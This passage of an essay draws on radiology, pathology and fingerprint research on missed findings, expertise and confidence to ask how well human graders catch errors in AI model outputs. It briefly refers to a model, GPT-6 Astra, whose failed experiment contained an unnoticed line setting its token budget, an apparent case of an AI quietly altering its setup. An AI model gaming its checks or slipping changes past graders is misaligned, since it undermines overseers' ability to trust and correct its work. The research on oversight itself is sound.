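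Researchers use a fixed viewing time to separate recognition errors from decision errors, which is somewhat arbitrary because some lesions take longer to recognise than others. When Berbaum's group instead classified misses by what readers said aloud as they worked, fewer counted as decision errors.

Satisfaction of search produces different kinds of misses in different tasks. In one of the chest X-ray studies that Wu and Wolfe review, 58% of such misses were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors and very few were search errors. Early stopping is a poor explanation for the decision and recognition errors, since the readers had already looked at the lesion. When untrained people looked for faint letter Ts among Ls, search errors were the largest group, at 38%. The forest scenes probably encouraged early stopping because the faces were well camouflaged and people couldn't be sure they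 had searched everywhere. A grader checking a long code change under a deadline is in much the same situation.

Making people look at everything in response would be a mistake. In one study of lung CT, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. Learning what to skip is part of becoming an expert. But it could mislead a grader of model outputs who learned where people tend to make errors, if the model makes them elsewhere.

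People are also bad at knowing what they have looked at. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. If graders are similarly unreliable about what they have read, a record of which files they opened will be better evidence than their assurance that they checked everything.

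### Checklists and other remedies

Tuddenham wanted radiologists to search films in a fixed order. Checklists are an obvious way to achieve that, with disappointing results so far in radiology.

The idea gained support by accident in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000). Berbaum and colleagues had 20 readers describe aloud what they were attending to, and the satisfaction-of-search effect disappeared. The researchers suspected that the readers had made up informal checklists to guide their commentary, so Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tried a printed checklist with the same X-rays in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006).

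The effect was absent again, but readers were less accurate overall, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those who had talked aloud. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend the checklist. They later suggested that it had disrupted the search because readers had to look away at a booklet and search in an order they had not chosen.

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, had 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud so that they could keep their eyes on the screen. When the image contained a nodule, they still reported fewer of the other abnormalities, an average of 17 instead of 21, but their false alarms also fell, from 17 to 13.

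When hits and false alarms both fall, the criterion has probably changed. Counting even their least confident reports, these radiologists detected 67% of the abnormalities without the nodule and 57% with it, while their false alarm rate fell from 24% to 18%. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.1 in both conditions, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.13 to 0.37. With the nodule present, the radiologists could still tell diseased from healthy tissue about equally well but were more reluctant to report disease. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had found the same pattern without a checklist in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. In that study, the added nodule made radiologists less willing to report anything else but didn't change their accuracy or reading time.

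To reduce graders' reluctance to report flaws, it might help to ask them to list every flaw they notice, however minor, and let someone else decide which ones matter. A checklist that tells them where to look will not do much about this reluctance.

Checklists have done better outside this series of experiments. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) gave a checklist to half of 40 students. On chest X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found about 50% of the abnormalities, more than students without one.

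The closest case to grading a model comes from radiotherapy, where software can draft treatment plans for a physicist to check. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors in automatically generated plans without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. All eight used the checklist in the second half of the study, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a follow-up with separate groups of trainees, the group without a checklist found 53% of errors and the group with one found 70%, but with 14 people the difference was not statistically significant. A checklist may suit this work better because a plan has a known set of items to verify.

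Researchers have tried several other remedies. Contrast dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, led radiologists to miss more of the others, perhaps because it drew their attention away from the darker areas. Software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Showing radiologists where their eyes had lingered helped them find lung nodules in a 1990 experiment, but later studies of eye-movement feedback in other kinds of search found little benefit.

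Training looks more promising, but its benefits may be narrow. Park, Branch and Hegdé (2022), in *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning*, trained novices to spot camouflaged objects against one type of background, such as foliage. After training, the participants no longer showed a significant satisfaction-of-search effect on that background, but they still did on one they had not practised with.

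The measure may have produced some of this change. An image with two targets counted as a success only if the person found both. Before training, people found easy targets about 75% of the time and hard ones about 30% of the time. If finding one target had no effect on finding the other, they would find both in only about 22% of the images, which would look like a drop from 30%. Training that made people nearly certain to find the easy target would close this gap without any change in satisfaction of search.

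### The prevalence effect

Most images in the experiments on satisfaction of search contained something to find, unlike most mammograms and most outputs of a good model. People who rarely find what they are looking for become more likely to miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects, in a task that resembled baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

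Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe then tested real mammography readers in the 2013 study that inserted known cases into a hospital's ordinary screening. The readers missed 30% of the cancers during screening. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half were cancers, they missed 12%.

Rarity may not explain all of that difference. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, but one in a research session has no consequences. The cases were the same, so harder images cannot explain the gap.

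Low prevalence can raise the miss rate in two ways. First, it can lead people to adopt a stricter criterion, c. If the radiologists' d′ stayed the same, a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 70% would mean that c rose by about 0.65. A reader with a false alarm rate of 20% in the research session would then have a rate of about 7% in the clinic. A stricter criterion is reasonable when errors are rare, because most flags are then false. Second, people who expect to find nothing spend less time on each image before moving on, so they miss the targets that take longest to find.

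When a model is usually right, its graders can be expected to miss a larger share of its errors as it improves. A qualifying test can therefore be misleading. Suppose graders miss 12% of the errors in a test batch where half of the outputs are wrong, and then grade 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The developer would expect them to miss 12 errors, but they would miss 30 if they reacted to rarity as the mammography readers did.

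A developer could check for this by scoring graders at the error rate they meet in practice, though that takes far more outputs. Planting known errors among the real outputs would give the developer cases to score and make errors more common.

### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss something large and strange because they are looking for something else. In the best-known demonstration in medicine, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest CT scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. The gorilla extended over five slices and was easy to see for anyone who knew it was there, but 20 of the radiologists did not notice it.

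Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla did look at it. Wu and Wolfe report that they spent nearly six seconds on the five slices and looked at the gorilla itself for about a third of a second on average. Most of these misses were therefore recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was not small, round or white.

Radiologists have pointed out that missing a gorilla is not comparable to missing a diagnosis, because gorillas do not occur in lungs and nobody trains to find them. Wolfe's group has since developed a more realistic test, in which volunteers search simultaneously for three specific pictures and for anything in three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They find the specific pictures easily but miss more than 30% of the items in the categories, even though they know to look for them.

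A rubric puts a grader in a similar position. Its criteria are specific targets, while "anything else that is wrong" is a very broad category. A detailed rubric should therefore help graders find the errors its author thought of, but it may make them worse at finding others. As a model improves, its familiar errors disappear first, so a growing share of the remaining errors will be unexpected. A grader checking GPT-6 Astra's experiment for invented references and arithmetic slips could easily have read the line that set the token budget without noticing anything odd.

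As a precaution, some graders could read the output without the rubric, or before seeing it. Testing would be needed to find out whether they would catch more of the unexpected errors, and how many of the expected ones they would miss as a result.

### From images to text

None of these experiments on satisfaction of search, rare targets or unexpected objects used written material, so their lessons for someone grading a report or a program are still predictions. Mechanisms that affect when people stop searching and what they report should carry over relatively well, because any kind of checking involves those decisions. A half-second lapse of attention after a first find should matter much less to someone who spends ten minutes on one step of a proof.

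Satisfaction of search would do no harm when the grader only has to pass or fail an output, because one serious error is enough to fail it. It becomes dangerous when the grader lists errors for someone to fix, because the author or model corrects the listed error and leaves the missed one in a version that everyone believes has been checked. Preference labels and rubric scores have a similar weakness, since an answer with three errors can get the same mark as an answer with one.

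The first finding may also be trivial or mistaken. Hollingworth and colleagues note that satisfaction of search is especially harmful in radiology when the first finding is a false alarm and the missed one is a cancer. Graders of a model that is usually right will often have only small flaws to find, such as an awkward phrase or a rounding slip, and may feel the job is done after reporting one.

Berbaum's design could test this with little change. A researcher could take a report that contains one subtle error, make a second version with an obvious error added elsewhere, and give each grader one version at random. The researcher would then compare how often graders find the subtle error in each version, and record how long they keep reading after they report the obvious one. If the effect were as large as it was for the novices in the forest scenes, a reliable test would need nearly 400 graders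 for each version, or fewer if each graded many reports.

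## Experts and novices tested on the same cases

In a reader study, researchers give the same real cases to people with different training and score everyone against the same reference standard. This avoids the problems with the laboratory searches and audits. Experience gave people little advantage in the laboratory searches for simulated lesions and camouflaged faces, but those tasks were unlike anything radiologists do at work. Audits cover real work, but each radiologist reads different scans, so a high miss rate may only mean that someone had harder cases.

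### Breast biopsies: the B-Path study

A pathologist looks at a slice of tissue under a microscope and assigns it to a category that largely determines treatment. For breast biopsies, the categories from least to most serious are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), known as the B-Path study, tested how consistently pathologists use these categories.

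The 115 participants all read breast biopsies in ordinary practice in eight US states. The researchers selected 240 biopsies, one slide each, and divided them into four sets of 60. Each participant read one set without a time limit, which produced 6,900 diagnoses. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference standard by diagnosing every case independently, then settling their differences in four one-day meetings.

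| Panel's diagnosis | Cases | Same diagnosis as the panel | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | – | 4% |

Participants agreed with the panel on 75% of all readings, but this average is a poor guide to everyday accuracy because atypia made up 30% of the test cases and makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice.

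The result also depends on how fine a distinction people have to make. When the same 6,900 diagnoses are scored only on whether a biopsy shows invasive cancer, sensitivity is 96% and specificity is almost 99%. Pathologists have more trouble with the middle categories, where they have to divide a continuous range of abnormality. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* similarly reports good agreement on high-grade DCIS but only moderate agreement on low-grade DCIS and one common type of atypia.

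The 27 participants whom the researchers classed as experts agreed with the panel 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Only six participants had completed specialist training in breast pathology, so most of the experts were classed that way because they said their colleagues considered them experts. Agreement varied slightly more with caseload, rising from 72% among pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week to 80% among those who read 20 or more.

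### Skin biopsies: the M-Path study

Joann Elmore, who led B-Path, once had a skin biopsy that received three different interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience led to M-Path, a similar study of moles and melanomas, which Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. In M-Path, 187 pathologists from ten US states each read 48 biopsies from a pool of 240, making 8,976 diagnoses in total. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without being told they had seen them before.

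Pathologists have dozens of names for these lesions, and they used an average of ten different terms for each case. The researchers therefore sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would call for. A panel of three specialists again set the reference standard.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists |
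|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| II | Moderately atypical mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| III | Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |

The last two columns group cases by the first pathologist's diagnosis instead of the panel's. Agreement is again highest at the two ends of the scale, and agreement in the middle is lower than in B-Path. A pathologist who called a lesion class II gave it the same class only about a third of the time on a second look.

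Participants matched the panel in 52% of all readings. The researchers estimate that a panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, where 83% of such biopsies are class I.

In 87% of the disagreements, the participant chose a less severe class than the panel did. If only classes IV and V count as invasive melanoma, the participants' sensitivity was 69% and their specificity 96%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3 and a criterion of about 0.6, so participants could distinguish invasive melanoma from other cases fairly well but were much more reluctant than the panel to diagnose it. Some apparent misses may therefore reflect a different threshold for diagnosis.

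### Fingerprints: experts against true novices

Everyone in B-Path and M-Path was a qualified pathologist. Fingerprint research compares experts with people who have no training, and the researchers know for certain which finger made each print.

In 2011 Jason Tangen, Matthew Thompson and Duncan McCarthy showed 36 pairs of prints to 37 qualified fingerprint examiners and 37 novices. Each pair had a simulated crime-scene print and a clean print from a possible suspect. In 12 pairs both prints came from the same finger, in 12 the clean print was a random one from somebody else, and in 12 it was a lookalike, chosen from the closest non-matching prints in a national police database.

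| Pairs | Examiners correct | Novices correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 92.1% | 74.5% | 17.6 |
| Different fingers, random | 100% | 77.0% | 23.0 |
| Different fingers, lookalike | 99.3% | 44.8% | 54.5 |

Checking a proposed match is much like grading a model's answer, and the lookalikes are like plausible wrong answers. The examiners rejected almost all of the lookalikes. The novices accepted more than half, which is worse than random guessing.

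The examiners were also cautious about declaring a match. Across all their comparisons, they wrongly accepted three lookalikes but rejected 35 true matches. A larger American study that year, by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, found the same caution among 169 examiners. They wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of non-matching pairs and wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches.

### How the advantage changes with difficulty

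Experts should gain little on errors that anyone can see, and little on errors so obscure that nobody can find them. A simple model makes this precise:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(catch) is the chance that a grader catches an error. It is 50% when the grader's ability equals the error's difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Educational testers use the same formula, called the Rasch model, to score exams. The table is only an illustration, with an imaginary expert of ability 2 and an imaginary novice of ability 0.

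| Difficulty | Expert catches | Novice catches | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 |

The gap between the two graders is widest at difficulty 1, halfway between their abilities. A developer who tested them only on easy errors, or only on extremely hard ones, would conclude that expertise hardly matters.

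Percentage points can understate the expert's advantage, though. At difficulty 5, the expert catches seven times as many errors as the novice, even though the difference is only four per hundred. At difficulty −2, the novice misses nearly seven times as many errors as the expert. Either difference might justify the expert's fee if a single miss could be disastrous.

M-Path data can be used to check the shape of this curve. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) divides the participants into 113 general pathologists and 74 dermatopathologists, who have specialist training or certification in skin pathology. The last column below shows the model's predictions if the specialists' ability is 0.62 higher on every case, the value that reproduces their overall lead of 12 points.

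| Class | General pathologists agree with panel | Specialists agree with panel | Actual gap in points | Gap in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 93.5% | about 90% | about −3 | 3 |
| II | 20.7% | 30.7% | 10 | 12 |
| III | 32.9% | 51.9% | 19 | 15 |
| IV | 33.8% | 56.5% | 23 | 15 |
| V | 70.6% | 74.3% | 4 | 11 |

The general pattern fits the model. Specialists had their largest lead in classes III and IV, where the generalists agreed with the panel only a third of the time, and little or no lead on plainly benign moles and thick melanomas. But the gaps vary more than the model allows, so a single number doesn't fully describe ability. Specialist training seems to help most with judging whether a lesion has become an early melanoma.

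The model also doesn't account for specialists doing slightly worse on benign moles. The difference may be chance, since the study had only 25 such cases. Specialists may also be more willing to give a serious diagnosis, which would help them in classes III and IV and hurt them in class I.

The data do not include tasks so hard that experts fail too. Fingerprint examiners were nearly perfect even on lookalikes, so that study covers only the easier range, where the gap between experts and novices widens as the task gets harder. Waite and colleagues describe a similar result in CT, where senior radiologists and advanced trainees found more of the faint lesions than junior trainees did, but all groups found the high-contrast ones about equally well. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, specialists scored about 65% and skilled non-specialists with internet access scored 34%, which would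 put it near the middle of the difficulty range.

Among qualified professionals, the difference in ability is much smaller than in the illustration. Elder, Piepkorn and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation*, estimated how much each kind of experience raised the odds of agreeing with the M-Path panel:

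- specialist training or certification multiplied the odds by 1.41
- five or more years of reading these lesions, by 1.22
- a caseload of at least 60 such lesions a month, by 1.18
- a practice in which they made up more than 10% of cases, by 1.14 (not statistically significant)

Together, these multiply the odds of agreement by about 2.3, which would raise agreement from 40% to 61%. The hypothetical expert's odds are 7.4 times the novice's.

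### When experience makes no difference

*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for experience even at middling difficulty. In the study, 157 dermatologists and trainees diagnosed magnified photographs of suspicious facial spots, all of which had a biopsy result. When choosing among six diagnoses, participants with less than a year of experience in this magnification technique were right 47.7% of the time, and those with more than eight years were right 49.1% of the time. When judging only whether the spot was malignant, the two groups were right 71.4% and 71.1% of the time.

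If years of experience measured ability, the model would predict a large gap between more and less experienced doctors at accuracy near 50%. Perhaps years of experience are a poor measure of ability, or perhaps many of the photographs did not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, in which case even the most skilled doctors would have needed a biopsy.

Some errors in model outputs are hard to catch because the grader lacks expert knowledge, and others because the grader isn't shown the evidence. In the case of GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment for Epoch AI, an average grader who had the run logs might have done better than an expert who had only the write-up.

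The dermatologists also rated how hard they found each case. On the spots they called easy, the most experienced group was right 60% of the time and the least experienced 47%. On the spots they called difficult, the most experienced group was right 37% of the time and the least experienced 48%. Each person sorted their own cases, though, and a spot that still seems difficult after eight years is probably harder than one that seems difficult to a beginner. Each photograph also had only about two readings on average, so the groups mostly judged different spots. These results therefore don't show that experience hurts on hard cases. To measure how experts' advantage changes with difficulty, researchers need a difficulty rating that does not come from the people they are testing.

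### Why expertise is narrow

In the model, each person has the same ability on every task, but real expertise depends heavily on the material. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists, who search images for a living, did no better than laypeople at finding the character Waldo in the crowded scenes of a children's picture book.

Kelly, Rainford and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images*, reached the same conclusion with 20 doctors, from interns in their first week to consultant radiologists. The doctors looked for hospital symbols on maps and for the odd one out among geometric shapes. Experience made no difference to how many targets they found or how their eyes moved, although the same groups had just differed clearly in finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. This is weak evidence because the test was so easy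 that even people of very different ability would get similar scores. Every group found an average of at least 5.6 of the six hospitals, and everyone found the odd shapes.

A test of face matching gives stronger evidence because it was hard and included experts from a neighbouring field. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues asked several groups to judge whether each of 20 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Forensic face examiners had a median AUC of 0.93, and students had 0.68. Fingerprint examiners, who also compare images for a living, scored 0.76, so most of their skill evidently did not carry over to faces. "Super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, scored 0.83, so aptitude can partly replace training.

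Aptitude seems to matter less as people learn. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which medical students who were good at finding hidden figures in drawings were also better at finding lung nodules. This correlation was absent among trainee and qualified radiologists.

Radiologists mostly learn about particular kinds of images. They know what healthy lungs look like, where disease tends to appear and which odd shapes are harmless. This knowledge doesn't help them with a street map. Their sensitivity can be selective even within a scan. In one study, experts were better at noticing medically important findings, such as nodules, than unimportant ones.

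M-Path shows how much specialization matters within a profession. The specialists agreed with the panel more often than the general pathologists did, although they were on average seven years younger and only 12% of them had read these skin lesions for at least 20 years, compared with 42% of the general pathologists. But the lesions made up a quarter or more of the caseload for 43% of the specialists and only 4% of the general pathologists.

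An AI developer who hires "a physician with 20 years of experience" to grade answers about skin pathology may therefore get less expertise than the description suggests. It would be more useful to know how many cases of this exact kind the person has judged recently. Relying on graders to report when a task is outside their competence is also risky, since Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, found that experts' confidence was no better than other pathologists' at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones.

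### When the reference panel disagrees

Fingerprint researchers can check an examiner's answer against the finger that left the print. In B-Path and M-Path, "accurate" means that a pathologist agreed with three specialists, who also disagreed with one another on the hardest cases.

The B-Path panel was unanimous on the first reading in 180 of the 240 cases. On average, a panel member's first diagnosis matched the final consensus for 97% of invasive cancers, 97% of DCIS cases and 91% of benign cases, but for only 80% of atypia. The participants' 48% on atypia should be compared with that 80% rather than with 100%. Even the 80% overstates the panel members' accuracy, because they helped to set the consensus they were scored against.

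Discussion can improve a panel's verdict. In one B-Path case, two of the three panel members overlooked a tiny focus of invasive cancer, so a majority vote would have missed it, but the panel confirmed the cancer when they met.

Larger panels also disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, review 792 suspicious skin lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 ultimately labelled non-invasive melanoma.

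For 72 lesions, no diagnosis had the support of five experts, so the most experienced panel member decided alone. This person diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and gave that diagnosis to 37 of the 72 lesions. A third of the thinnest invasive melanomas in the final data were labelled by this person alone. Anyone who uses the data to score a pathologist or train an AI model will therefore be comparing them with one person's judgement on many of the hardest cases.

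A little arithmetic shows how an imperfect panel distorts scores. Suppose the verdict is yes or no, the grader is right with probability p, the panel is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Then:

measured accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Scoring graders against an imperfect panel underrates those who err independently of it and overrates those who share its mistakes. If the panel is right 80% of the time, a perfect grader scores 80%, and a grader who is right 90% of the time and errs independently scores 74%. A grader who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel scores 100% while being right only 80% of the time.

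This could explain part of the specialists' lead in M-Path, since they and the panel belong to the same subspecialty and may have learned the same conventions. But Elder and colleagues also found that specialists were more likely to repeat their own diagnosis when they saw the same slide months later, which is evidence of skill that does not depend on the panel. Consistency does not prove that they were right, but someone who gives the same slide two different diagnoses must be wrong at least once.

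The same reasoning limits how accurate the pathologists could have been, without relying on a panel. If two pathologists put the same lesion in different classes, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy is at most (1 + agreement) ÷ 2. Pairs of M-Path participants agreed 55% of the time, which limits their average accuracy to 77.5% and means at least 22% of the diagnoses were wrong. Judged against the panel's diagnoses, 48% were wrong. How much of the difference to count as real error depends on how far one trusts the panel.

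In M-Path, the researchers also replaced the panel's diagnosis with the most common diagnosis among the specialist participants, and then among all participants. Disagreement in classes II, III and IV stayed above 40% each time. The low agreement is therefore not just the result of an unusual panel of three experts, though the most common diagnosis can be wrong too. Determining which diagnoses were right would require knowing what happened to the patients, and for B-Path, Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict this better than the participants' do.

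Some of the disagreement may also matter little. When Clayton and colleagues reanalysed M-Path, they merged classes I and II because pathologists separated them poorly and the clinical difference was small. On the original counts, merging the two raises agreement on class II lesions from 25% to 87%. If expert graders of model outputs keep disagreeing over whether a flaw is minor or moderate, the developer should check whether the distinction would affect any decision before paying for more expertise.

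## Whether graders know when they are wrong

A grader who sometimes misses errors can still be useful if they know when they are unsure, because they can pass those cases to someone better able to judge. An overseer who relies on these referrals needs to know how far to trust the grader's confidence.

### How researchers measure confidence

Confidence can mislead because it is poorly calibrated or because it has low metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, say researchers often confuse the two.

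Graders can be good at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones but bad at estimating how often they are right, or the other way round. Suppose two graders each judge 100 outputs and get 60 right. Grader A, an example from Fleming and Lau, is 90% confident in every right verdict and 80% confident in every wrong one. Grader B is 60% confident every time.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
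| Share of verdicts that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 86% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 26 points | 0 points |
| Metacognitive AUC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.240 |

The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the share right. Because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others, researchers also group verdicts by stated confidence and check each group:

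calibration error = sum of [n × (f − c)²] ÷ N

In the formula, n is the number of verdicts in a group, f is their stated confidence, c is the share of them that were right, and N is the total number of verdicts. The result is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.8²) ÷ 100, or 0.262, for grader A and zero for grader B.

The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity is an AUC calculated from the grader's own verdicts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If people report only high or low confidence, the formula is short:

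metacognitive AUC = (1 + H − F) ÷ 2

H is the share of right verdicts given with high confidence, and F is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Grader B scores slightly better, but metacognitive sensitivity is the quality that matters for deciding which verdicts to recheck. An overseer could find all of grader A's errors by rechecking the verdicts marked 80%, while grader B's confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts are wrong.

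The AUC does not depend on how confident a person is in general, but it does depend on how well they do the task, which Fleming and Lau warn about, as does *The future of metacognition research*. Someone who guesses on every case cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however self-aware they are. A low AUC on hard material may therefore reflect the material more than the person.

### Overconfidence on hard cases

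In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 US general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

The internists were almost as confident on the harder cases as on the easier ones, with ratings less than one point lower out of 10, even though their accuracy fell by about nine-tenths. How overconfident they were depends on how one reads the scale. If 7.2 out of 10 means 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. But a doctor who gives a 7 may only mean "fairly sure", or "surer than last time", and may not expect to be right seven times out of ten.

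Two hard cases are a small sample, and cases that nearly everyone gets wrong may be unusually misleading. Researchers who choose such cases will find more overconfidence than doctors show in ordinary practice. But training could select model outputs in a similar way, since it tends to leave the errors that graders overlook.

More confident internists also asked for fewer further tests. Overconfidence can thus discourage the very checks that would have exposed the error.

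### Pathologists' insight into their own errors

Clayton and colleagues measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their incorrect ones, in M-Path and B-Path, where pathologists had rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 6. The mean AUC was 0.64 for the 187 who read skin biopsies and 0.66 for the 115 who read breast biopsies, which is better than chance (0.5) but far from reliable.

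Individual AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.87 in M-Path and from 0.47 to 0.85 in B-Path. The lowest were no better than guessing, but each AUC comes from only 48 or 60 diagnoses. If every pathologist had a true AUC of 0.65, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08. The observed standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.09, which suggests the real differences between pathologists are only about half as large as they look.

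In M-Path, experts had a mean AUC of 0.65 and the others 0.63. In B-Path, both groups averaged 0.66. Experience made no significant difference either, and in M-Path the pathologists with less than five years of experience had the highest average, 0.67. AUC was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy. Noise in individual scores could hide a weak correlation, but the groups were large enough that a big advantage for experts would probably have appeared.

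These AUCs may be somewhat too low because participants rated their confidence in the exact diagnostic term, but the researchers scored only the broader class. A pathologist could doubt the term while being sure of the class.

The participants also said whether they would have wanted a second opinion. In the researchers' model, the odds that M-Path pathologists with an AUC of 0.8 would want one were 4.59 times as high when they were wrong as when they were right. For pathologists with an AUC of 0.5, the ratio was 1.18, not significantly different from 1. So if both groups wanted second opinions on 30% of their right diagnoses, the pathologists with an AUC of 0.8 would want them on 66% of their wrong diagnoses, and those with an AUC of 0.5 would want them on 34%. The B-Path results were similar.

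Part of this relationship is expected, because people ask for help when they feel unsure, and the researchers measured requests for help and confidence on the same cases. Nobody received a second opinion, so it is unknown how many errors one would have corrected.

### How many errors escalation would catch

Suppose a grader gives 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and the overseer sends the 200 least confident verdicts to a second grader. Suppose also that confidence is normally distributed among both right and wrong verdicts, with the same spread. The average confidence of right verdicts is then √2 × z(AUC) standard deviations above that of wrong ones, which is 0.54 for an AUC of 0.65 and 1.19 for 0.8.

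| Metacognitive AUC | Wrong verdicts among the 200 sent on | Share of all wrong verdicts | Error rate in the 800 kept | Verdicts to send on to include 80% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 0.65 | 67 | 34% | 17% | 653 |
| 0.80 | 102 | 51% | 12% | 451 |

With an AUC of 0.65, about what the pathologists achieved, the overseer catches a third of the errors by sending on 200 verdicts. Sending on 200 at random would catch a fifth. To catch 80% of the errors, the overseer would have to send on nearly two-thirds of the work, and it might then be simpler to grade everything twice. Even these figures assume that the second grader gets every case right.

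The normal curves are a simplification. Fleming and Lau point out that confidence in right and wrong answers is unlikely to be distributed this way. People also give the top rating so often that the least confident fifth may be impossible to pick out.

*What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which sixteen British pathologists each read the cases in their specialty twice, once under a microscope and once on a screen, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of 16,187 rated diagnoses, 765 differed from the consensus in a way likely to change the patient's treatment, and the pathologists had rated their confidence at 7 for 514 of those. Rechecking only the diagnoses rated below 7 would have missed two-thirds of these serious errors.

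Low confidence was a good but rare warning sign. Of the 35 diagnoses that pathologists gave a confidence rating of 1 to 3, 15 (43%) were seriously wrong, compared with about 5% of all diagnoses. But those 15 made up only 2% of the serious errors, and only six of the 16 pathologists ever gave such a low rating.

Evans and colleagues found that, after adjusting for case difficulty and other factors, pathologists were less confident when their diagnosis differed trivially from the consensus than when it differed seriously. Perhaps they recognise the borderline cases where two names for a lesion are both defensible, and express most of their doubt about those. Graders of model outputs might likewise hesitate over whether a flaw is minor or moderate but be quite sure about a conclusion that is wrong.

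### Good insight despite overconfidence

Some physicians do better than these results suggest. *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) asked 52 French physicians to decide whether each of 60 patients with headaches needed urgent investigation. The physicians rated their confidence on a scale from random guessing to certainty. The researchers scored these endpoints as 50% and 100% so they could compare confidence directly with accuracy on a two-way choice.

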